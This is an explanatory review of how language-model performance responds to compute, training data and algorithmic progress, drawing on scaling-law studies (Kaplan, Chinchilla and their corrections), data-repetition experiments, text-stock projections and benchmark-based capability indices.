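# How sensitive AI progress is to compute, data and algorithms: measured estimates and expert beliefs

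## What is being measured, and what "half as much" can mean

Since the early 2010s, developers have improved AI systems by training them with more computing power, more and better data, and better algorithms. The sensitivity of AI progress to one of these inputs is how much the systems' performance would differ if developers had had more or less of it. Forecasters need this to estimate how a chip shortage or a funding slump would affect the pace of AI progress. Some researchers estimate sensitivity from training experiments and statistics on released models, while others ask experts.

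The results can look very far apart. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which drew 738 responses from machine learning researchers, one question asked respondents to imagine that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 5 over a period when it had actually fallen by a factor of 20. The median answer was that AI capabilities would have progressed 60% less. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted a formula to the training runs of language models. By that formula, halving the computing power used to train a model raises its error by about 3.5%.

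These figures may well measure different things. A sensitivity is how much the output would change if one input changed and the others stayed fixed. It depends on which input changes, by how much, what is held fixed and the unit of the output. The survey question and the formula differ on nearly all of these.

### Compute, data and algorithms

A language model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and N is how many it has. Developers train the model on text split into tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, and D is the number of tokens. At each token, the model produces probabilities for the next one, and training adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually comes next more probable.

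Loss is the average error in these predictions, so lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. A loss of 2.00 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5% for the right token. If the loss rises by 3.5%, to 2.07, that probability drops to 12.6%.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second, a measure of a chip's speed, is a different thing.) A simple rule links compute, written C, to the other two quantities:

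C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes another 4 operations. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* attributes 2 of these to calculating the correction for the parameters themselves and 2 to calculating the signal that earlier layers need. The rule omits some small terms, such as the extra work for long passages of text, but it is good enough for most purposes.

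Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the product of parameters and tokens, which gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla. They chose the model size and token count to match the compute budget of an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute divided between fewer parameters and more tokens, Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects.

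The rule also means that a developer cannot cut data without changing compute or model size. Halving the tokens halves compute if the model stays the same size, and keeping compute fixed requires doubling the parameters. "Half as much data" can therefore mean at least two experiments, which give different results.

Algorithms have no natural unit, so researchers measure algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that this compute halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. The compute-equivalent gain of a single improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain over some fixed older method, which equals the compute a developer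 would have needed to get the same result with the older method.

The name "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading, because the measure also includes gains from better data. For this reason, a contributor to the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, prefers "software progress". If a lab filters its training text more carefully and reaches the same score with a third of the compute, this counts as a threefold algorithmic gain even though the algorithm is unchanged.

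### What lies behind the inputs, and how fast they grow

Money, hardware prices and researchers affect an AI model only through compute, data and algorithms, which affect it directly. In a forecasting model from Epoch AI, for example, investment and the number of operations a dollar buys determine physical FLOP, which algorithmic progress turns into effective FLOP.

Halving funding is hard to interpret because money pays for several parts of this chain at once. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that chips and staff were the largest costs of developing frontier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars each. A lab with half the money could buy fewer chips, employ fewer people, or borrow to make up some of the difference. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt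 behind a data center program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Training costs have grown 3.5× per year, and AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% per year since 2023. The periods do not match exactly, but 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, so these two trends roughly account for the growth in compute, with spending contributing about three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. Cottier and colleagues had found slower cost growth, 2.4× per year from 2016. Some of the extra spending has paid for longer training runs, as their length has grown about 1.4× per year since 2020, according to Epoch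 AI.

The 5× figure is better supported for the years up to early 2025 than for the period since, because the leading companies now disclose little about individual training runs. The largest known run is still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Company totals provide some evidence about the more recent trend, although they also include compute used for research experiments and serving users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about 4× per year in 2024 and 2025, and reports that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures don't suggest that growth in compute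 had stalled by late 2026.

### Halving a level and halving growth

Suppose compute grows ten-million-fold, or 7 orders of magnitude, over a decade. This is close to what happened. In Epoch AI's model list, the image classifier AlexNet (2012) took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train and Google's language model PaLM (2022) took 2.5 × 10²⁴, a rise of 6.7 orders of magnitude.

"Half as much" compute can mean two things. Developers could end the decade with half the compute they actually had, which removes 0.3 of the 7 orders of magnitude of growth. Or compute could grow only half as far on a logarithmic scale, which removes 3.5 of the 7 orders and leaves developers with about 1/3,200 of the actual amount.

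| | Halving the level | Halving the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over the decade | 5,000,000-fold | about 3,200-fold |
| Orders of magnitude lost, out of 7 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Rise in final loss, by the formula of Kaplan and colleagues | 3.5% | about 50% |
| Time to make up the lost compute at 5× per year | 5 months | 5 years |

With half the growth in compute since AlexNet, PaLM would have been trained with about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. With half the level of compute, it would still have been among the largest models of its day. The 50% in the table is rough because the formula omits the part of the loss that no model can remove. Even so, the formula gives a trivial effect for half the level and a very large one for half the growth.

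The survey contains both kinds of question. The questions on researchers (500 where there had been 1,000) and funding ($10 million a year for a lab that had $20 million) are about halving a level. The question on algorithms is about halving growth, since it describes "half as much progress" over the decade. The question on training data is hard to classify because it describes half as much effort going into enlarging datasets, but its example is a world with half as many datasets.

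The hardware question is the easiest to misinterpret. It asks respondents to imagine that costs fell by a factor of 5 instead of 20, which AI Impacts told them is about half as much on a logarithmic scale. This halves the growth of hardware price-performance, but it would leave a lab with an unchanged budget with a quarter of its compute, a reduction of 0.6 orders of magnitude. Because most of the growth in compute came from spending, that reduction is much closer to halving the level of compute than to halving its growth. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, it would raise a model's loss by about 7%. A respondent who imagined the whole growth of compute cut in half would have had reason to give a much higher answer than one who worked out the factor of four.

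### The choice of output

The formula gives a percentage of loss, while the survey question was about a percentage of progress, which can be measured in more than one way. Under the formula, ten-million-fold growth in compute cuts loss by 55%, while half that growth on a logarithmic scale cuts it by 33%. Halving the growth therefore gives 40% less progress if progress is measured as the fall in loss, and 50% less if it is measured as the fall in the logarithm of loss.

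Benchmark scores cannot fall below the level of guessing or rise above 100%, so the same cut in compute may lower a score by many points in the middle of the range and by almost none at either end. Indices that combine many benchmarks can avoid this problem. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, but a point has no clear meaning outside the index.

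Delay is easier to understand. With compute doubling every 5.2 months, a lab at half the frontier level is 5.2 months behind in compute. It is less far behind in performance because its algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given result also halves every 8 months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, effective compute doubles about every 3 months, so the lab's performance is about 3 months behind. That would be 3 or 4 points on the capabilities index. The conversion to points assumes that the index's recent trend reflects only effective compute, which is doubtful because labs have changed so much about how they train models.

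Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how much slower compute growth would delay AI progress. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that AI agents complete with 50% success. The time horizon doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, it depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. From the steady past growth of both compute and the time horizon, they derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so the time horizon would grow half as fast if compute did.

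This result assumes that algorithmic progress slows too, because slower growth in compute means fewer experiments. At the rates above (0.7 orders of magnitude a year from compute and about 0.45 from algorithms), halving compute growth would remove about 30% of the growth in effective compute if algorithms kept improving at their old rate. If algorithmic progress fell by half too, it would remove 50%. Both figures are valid, but anyone who says "half the compute growth" should specify whether algorithmic progress also slows.

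The meaning of "half as much" progress also depends on the units. Over the six years to 2025, the time horizon doubled about ten times, a 1,250-fold rise. At half that growth rate, it would have doubled about five times, a 35-fold rise. That is 50% less progress measured in doublings and 97% less measured in minutes.

The model assumes that compute, not researchers' labor, limits algorithmic progress, which is contestable. Whitfill and colleagues tested one of its predictions on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share their algorithms. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top, but Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive.

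Under OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. This moves the forecast arrival of AI agents that complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029, based on the old trend, to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is 7 years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

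## Training experiments that vary model size, data and compute

The most direct evidence on how much compute and data matter comes from scaling studies. Researchers train dozens or hundreds of language models that differ only in size and number of training tokens, then fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the resulting losses. Because the researchers choose these inputs, they can be fairly sure that the inputs caused the differences in loss. Causes are much harder to separate in released models, because companies that spend more on compute usually also have newer algorithms and better data.

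### How a scaling study works

The researchers first fix the network architecture, the training text, and the settings of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. They then choose a grid of model sizes and token counts, usually evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and train a model at each point.

Many points on the grid use the same compute, because C ≈ 6ND allows either a small model trained on many tokens or a large one trained on few. For a given compute budget, the loss is lowest at an intermediate model size, because a very small model lacks the capacity to benefit from all the text and a very large one is trained on too little. The researchers find this lowest point for several budgets and measure how it shifts as compute increases. If the best model size grows as C^a, the best number of tokens must grow as C^(1−a), because compute is proportional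 to their product. With a = 0.5, the best model for ten times the compute is 3.2 times as large and is trained on 3.2 times as many tokens.

A grid of training runs has to vary model size and token count separately, because if the two rise in step in every run, researchers can't separate their effects on loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the same formula to runs on Wikipedia text from two different grid designs. The coefficient for model size was 4.3 million with one design and 239 with the other.

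### Two conflicting laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, in sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The runs used 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They found that loss follows a power law in each input when the others are plentiful, so every halving of that input raises the loss by the same percentage.

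| Input | Exponent | Rise in loss when the input halves |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, with ample data | 0.076 | 5.4% |
| Data, with a large model | 0.095 | 6.8% |
| Compute, with the best split | 0.050 | 3.5% |

Halving compute raises the loss the least because a developer can divide the cut between model size and training data. In this fit, the best response is to shrink the model by 40% and the number of tokens by 17%. The shape of the network mattered little by comparison. With the number of parameters fixed, varying the ratio of width to depth 40-fold changed the loss by only a few percent.

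The exponent a was 0.73, which implied that developers should use extra compute mostly to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a model should be about 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice when they trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Gopher (280 billion) and MT-NLG (530 billion) on about 300 billion tokens each.

Hoffmann and colleagues ran a larger study, with over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated a in three ways:

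- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each and picked out the run with the lowest loss at every level of compute. This gave a = 0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, trained models of many sizes at each, and fitted a parabola to find the best size. This gave 0.49.
- They fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs at once. This gave 0.46.

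All three estimates imply that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, and the first two put the best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers also compared the two laws at a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, where the optimal size was 4.7 billion parameters under the older law and 2.9 billion under the new one. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. Chinchilla was a second test of the same kind, with several hundred times the compute.

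### Why the laws disagreed

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the disagreement by reproducing the older result and then correcting one thing at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a dataset of filtered web text:

| Setup | Exponent a | Best tokens per parameter, over the budgets tested |
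|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run's length | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned to each model size | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The reproduction starts above 0.73 because the original raw estimate was 0.88, before Kaplan and colleagues adjusted it for batch size. Batch size is the number of tokens the model processes between updates to its parameters.

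The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understated the compute of the largest models in the reproduction by about 10% and of the smallest by about 90%. Warmup is the early phase of training, in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) rises gradually. The original study used a warmup of 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which for small models was longer than the optimal training run. These models needed extra tokens to get past the warmup, so small budgets seemed to call for more data than they did. The fixed batch size was also too large for small models, leaving them with only a few hundred adjustments.

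Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected another cause, the schedule for lowering the learning rate. Correcting it changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final row of the table uses a constant learning rate.

Each of these faults has less effect as models get larger. Studies that train small models to predict large ones are especially vulnerable, because an error in the small models' results changes the slope of the fitted line.

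Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. The older study did not count embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. These are a negligible part of a large model, but in models built like Chinchilla they make up half the total when the rest of the network has about 10 million parameters. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in the older study's size range, then dropped the embedding parameters from the count. This raised the exponent a from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters and 0.74 without the embeddings.

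The disagreement that matters more for sensitivity is how fast loss falls with compute. The older study's exponent was 0.057 before the batch-size adjustment and 0.050 after it, while the Chinchilla formula implies 0.155 to 0.178. But the Chinchilla exponent applies only to the loss above a floor that no model can get below, while the older exponent applies to the whole loss. When Pearce and Song fitted the older kind of curve to data generated from the Chinchilla formula, again using small models and not counting embeddings, they got 0.066 to 0.069. The experiments therefore largely agree, and most of the apparent threefold gap comes from the choice of curve and whether embeddings are counted.

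The exponent for the loss above the floor is still somewhat uncertain. Porian and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.1 in their own tuned runs, which means that halving compute raises this part of the loss by 7%, compared with 13% for an exponent of 0.178.

### The Chinchilla formula and its correction

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to all their runs has three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

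E, the irreducible loss, is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because even someone who knew everything about a language could not be certain of the next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and it would remain even after training on unlimited text. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. Together, these last two terms are the reducible loss.

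The exponents α and β determine how fast each term shrinks. With the published β of 0.28, for example, halving the tokens multiplies the data term by 2^0.28, or 1.21.

The published constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the study's other two methods gave about 20, and the researchers had trained Chinchilla at 20. The published interval for a, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Chinchilla Scaling* that an interval this narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs.

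Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 of the runs from a chart in the paper's PDF. They read model size and compute from the position of each point and loss from its color. They then dropped five outliers with very few tokens per parameter and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Published | Corrected (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.817 (0.03) |
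| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (125) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

There were two causes. The original fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it had found the best constants. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed this. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

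The standard error of B is more than half of B. This has little effect on the fit's predictions within the range of the data, because a higher B goes with a higher β and their effects nearly cancel. The uncertainty grows outside that range. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the corrected fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

Later checks mostly support a ratio near 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts differ by up to 15% from what a standard formula gives for the same architectures. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts and got about 20 each time. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) estimated 60 ± 38 from Pythia, a separate family of models, which is higher but too imprecise to contradict 20.

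### What halving an input does to the loss

Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its size term is 0.081 and its data term is 0.075. Adding these to the constant term of 1.817 gives a predicted loss of 1.974 (the terms shown are rounded). Halving compute while keeping the same ratio of tokens to parameters means dividing both by the square root of two. This raises the size term to 0.092, the data term to 0.085 and the predicted loss to 1.994.

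| Change | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Half the tokens | 1.972 (+1.8%) | 1.996 (+1.1%) |
| Half the parameters | 1.959 (+1.1%) | 1.996 (+1.1%) |
| Half the compute, with both divided by √2 | 1.964 (+1.4%) | 1.994 (+1.0%) |
| Half the tokens and twice the parameters | 1.954 (+0.9%) | 1.978 (+0.2%) |

With the published constants, halving the tokens raises loss over 50% more than halving the parameters does, but with the corrected constants the two increases are the same. The published constants also imply that Chinchilla was too large for its compute, so they make it better to halve the parameters alone than to cut both parameters and tokens.

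With the corrected constants, halving the training data raises the loss by 1.1% if the developer saves the compute, and by 0.2% if the developer uses it to train a larger model. The second option changes the ratio of data to model size by a factor of four, so getting the ratio wrong by that much raises the loss very little.

Halving compute raises the loss by 1%, which lowers the typical probability of the right token from 13.9% to 13.6%. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues gives a 3.5% rise for the same cut. Their formula has no floor, the part of the loss that more compute can't remove, and at Chinchilla's scale the floor makes up 92% of the loss. Halving compute raises the reducible loss, the part above the floor, by 13%. Neither 1% nor 13% is the right measure in general, but only the reducible loss can respond to more compute.

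With half the growth in compute (3.5 orders of magnitude less), a developer using the same ratio of tokens to parameters would have trained a model with about 1.2 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives this model a loss of 2.48, which is 25% above Chinchilla's. This increase is about half what the older formula gives, and the estimate is also better supported because a model of this size lies within the range of the experiments.

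These results hold near the best ratio, but many developers deliberately move away from it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter minimizes only the training loss for a fixed training budget. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company with many users may prefer to train one for much longer. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) write in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that developers now train such models on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter.

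With Chinchilla's compute, this ratio would mean training a model with 7 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.03 for this model, 3% above Chinchilla's, at a tenth of the size. Halving the tokens would raise its loss by 0.5%, while halving its parameters would raise it by 2.4%. By this formula, a shortage of text would do little harm to a company that trains models like this.

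### Where the formula becomes unreliable

The Chinchilla formula adds a term for size to a term for data, so it implies that halving the tokens raises the loss by the same amount in a large model as in a small one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption on two grids with 404 and 134 configurations of size and tokens. They found that the two inputs interact, with extra data helping large models more than small ones. They propose a formula that raises the sum of the two terms to a power k:

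L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. For any other value of k, the effect of one input depends on the other, as in the formula of Kaplan and colleagues.

Inside the grids, the Chinchilla formula was off by about 0.8% on average. Its errors reached several percent where tokens and parameters were most out of balance, so the example with 2,000 tokens per parameter may be less reliable. The formula was also less accurate for models well beyond the grids. In one dataset, its average error for these models was 5.2%, compared with 0.7% for the new formula, but this is based on only three runs. In the other dataset, which had seven such runs, the two formulas had similar errors (2.5% and 2.3%).

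An error of 5% is several times the effect of halving compute. Much of the error would cancel when comparing two similar models, since the formula would be wrong about both in the same direction, but it would not cancel in comparisons across several orders of magnitude. At the compute of the largest current models, the best ratios of tokens to parameters under the two formulas differ by a factor of 100. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the Chinchilla ratio holds despite errors in the parameter counts, but they did not test whether it holds under a different formula.

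Frontier models are also far outside the range of any published grid of training experiments. The fixed-budget experiments behind the Chinchilla law stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the largest known training run used about 170,000 times more. Hoffmann and colleagues could compare only two large models, Chinchilla and Gopher, and they saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets than a power law predicts.

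The fitted constants also depend on the training recipe, which includes the kind of text and the architecture. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* reports a fitted data exponent of 0.87 on Cosmopedia, a dataset of synthetic text, more than twice the corrected Chinchilla value. Text that is easier to learn, or a better architecture, can change both the level of the loss and how quickly it falls with scale. A scaling study holds the recipe fixed, which makes its causal claims strong, but it can only measure the effect of more compute or data under that recipe. It cannot measure how much of the past decade's progress came from changing the recipe.

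Loss also doesn't measure usefulness, so a 1% rise in loss from halving compute does not mean that the model is 1% worse. Porian and colleagues point out that most of the abilities people care about do not appear in models as small as the ones in their study. A small difference in loss can also accompany a large difference in ability. The corrected formula predicts a loss for Gopher that is only 1.3% higher than Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher on MMLU.

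### Repeating scarce text

The formulas so far assume that every token is new. A lab that runs short of text can make several passes, called epochs, through the same dataset. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the extra epochs help, using about 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, trained for up to 1,500 epochs.

Their formula replaces the number of tokens D with an effective number D′:

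D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. Each repetition is worth a little less than the one before, and the constant R* sets how quickly the value falls. Its estimated value from the experiments is about 15. After 15 repetitions, a further pass is worth about 37% as much as the same amount of new text.

| Passes through the text | Worth this many passes of new text | Average value of a token |
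|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.97 | 98% |
| 4 | 3.72 | 93% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 66% |
| Unlimited | 16 | close to 0% |

In a direct test, the researchers trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion unique tokens, and another of the same size on four passes over 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) still assumes that repeating data for up to four passes does almost no harm.

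Halving the supply of text can raise the loss much less than halving the number of training tokens, because a lab can reuse text. If Chinchilla's developers had found only 700 billion tokens and gone through them twice, the effective number of tokens would have fallen by under 2%, and by the corrected formula the loss would have risen by about 0.02%. This figure is rough because it combines constants from two different studies, but it is about 50 times smaller than the effect of halving the training tokens. Repetition helps less if a lab already makes 16 passes over its text. If it lost half the text and made 32 passes over the rest, it would lose a third of its effective tokens.

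Too much repetition can also cause overfitting, where a model starts to memorize its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. The formula leaves this effect out. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting in some of their longest runs and excluded most of those runs when fitting the formula.

Kim and colleagues studied how well a lab could do with unlimited compute but a fixed amount of text, in this case 200 million tokens. With the standard recipe, more passes over the text eventually raised the loss, and so did a larger model. The best model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than the best one with 600 million. Larger models did better again with much stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero and so discourages memorization. The best value for large models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss approached a limit of 3.43 as model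 size increased.

Ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their outputs, got below this limit. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better together than the projected limit for a single model of any size. Tuning the settings for large ensembles lowered the limit to a loss of 3.27. Letting both the number of models and their size grow lowered it further. Even with unlimited compute, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that loss.

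Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but the researchers trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement. Ensembles also helped with a more practical task, further training an existing model on mathematical text, where they did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion.

A fivefold gain in data efficiency would more than make up for halving the text supply twice. It is uncertain whether frontier models could achieve this gain, because Chinchilla's training set was 7,000 times larger than the one in the main experiments. Kim and colleagues found a similar advantage in their runs with more tokens, and their fitted curves predict that it continues, but this is a long extrapolation. The gain also takes a great deal of compute, so the finding is best read as evidence that compute can partly replace data. Sensitivity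 to data therefore depends on compute, and a shortage of text would hurt a lab more if it had less compute to spare.

### How much text there is

Kim and colleagues cite annual growth rates of 3% for web text and 300% for compute spent on pre-training, the main phase of training on text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projected that training sets would match the size of the entire stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers overtrain their models.

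*Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) puts the stock of high-quality human text at about 400 trillion tokens, almost 300 times Chinchilla's training set. The figure is second-hand and has no error range, so it is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It also excludes synthetic text. Villalobos and colleagues list synthetic text as one possible way around the limit on human text, along with transfer from other kinds of data and better data efficiency. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* presents synthetic text as less promising because it tends to lack the variety of human language.

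The scaling laws give an estimate of when this stock would become a constraint. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on a single pass over 400 trillion tokens would have 20 trillion parameters and need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is roughly 100 times the compute of the largest known training run, from July 2025. If compute keeps growing 5× per year and all of it goes into pre-training, developers would reach that level in 2028, about three years after that run.

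A lab that overtrains its model at 200 tokens per parameter would use up the stock of text with a tenth of the compute, about 1.4 years sooner. Repeating the text would delay that date. The best number of tokens grows only with the square root of compute, so four passes over the text would be enough for 16 times the compute, which adds 1.7 years.

Because of the same square root, the date doesn't depend much on the size of the stock. If there were half as much usable text, developers would reach the limit with a quarter of the compute, about 10 months earlier.

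## Compute and capabilities across released models

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do because it averages over every token, and most tokens in ordinary text reveal little about whether a model can do mathematics or write code. To link compute to capabilities, researchers compare the scores of released models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

Comparing compute and capabilities across released models is inexpensive and covers models far larger than those in published scaling studies, but it gives weaker evidence about causes than training experiments do.

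### Observational scaling laws

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute rises. Researchers straighten this curve by converting a score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each tenfold rise in compute then adds about the same amount to the log-odds.

Such a line holds only within a model family, a set of models that a developer built in different sizes with the same recipe. Most families have three to five sizes, too few for a reliable fit. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pooled 77 models from 21 families instead. They assumed that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into a few underlying capabilities:

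S = θ log C + ν

log-odds of success on a task = βS + α

S is a model's capability and C is its training compute. Each family has its own θ and ν. Each task has its own β and α, which are the same for every family.

To measure S, the researchers looked for weighted combinations of scores on eight benchmarks that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, which roughly measures general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together accounted for about 97%. Within each model family, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

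The equation for tasks doesn't contain compute, so it also works for models whose developers don't disclose it. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. The equation for capability matters more for sensitivity. Its slope can differ between model families, so the effect of more compute depends on the training recipe.

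### An index that merges many benchmarks

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with this formula:

score = σ(a(M − D))

M is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Models scored on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, making it possible to compare two models that were never scored on the same one.

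The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and the researchers set them by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, so the formula predicts a score of 83% on WinoGrande. The fit uses no information about compute or release dates, so any link between capability and compute comes from the data.

Epoch AI applies this method in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One original unit equals about 24 points on this scale. A single number hides differences between skills. Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula still accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

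### What ten times the compute is worth

Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute within three families of Meta's Llama models. The table shows their slopes converted to points on the index.

| Models used for the slope | Points per tenfold rise in compute | Points lost by halving compute |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 9.9 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Average of the three families | 9.2 | 2.8 |
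| All models with known compute | 12.1 | 3.6 |

The last row is higher because models with more compute also tend to be newer, so its estimate includes some of the gains from better algorithms and data. Estimates within a family avoid most of this bias, but each uses only four models.

Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 give a rough check on how much capabilities improve with compute. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 15 points higher than the version with 7 billion. Meta trained both on the same number of tokens, so the larger model used ten times as much compute. The three sizes of Llama 3.1 span a 51-fold range of compute, and their scores rise by an average of 8 points for each tenfold increase. The first 9-fold increase added 10.1 points, and the next 6-fold increase added 3.5. Meta trained all three models on the same text, which was far more than the best amount for the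 smallest, so some of the first gain came from a better balance between model size and data.

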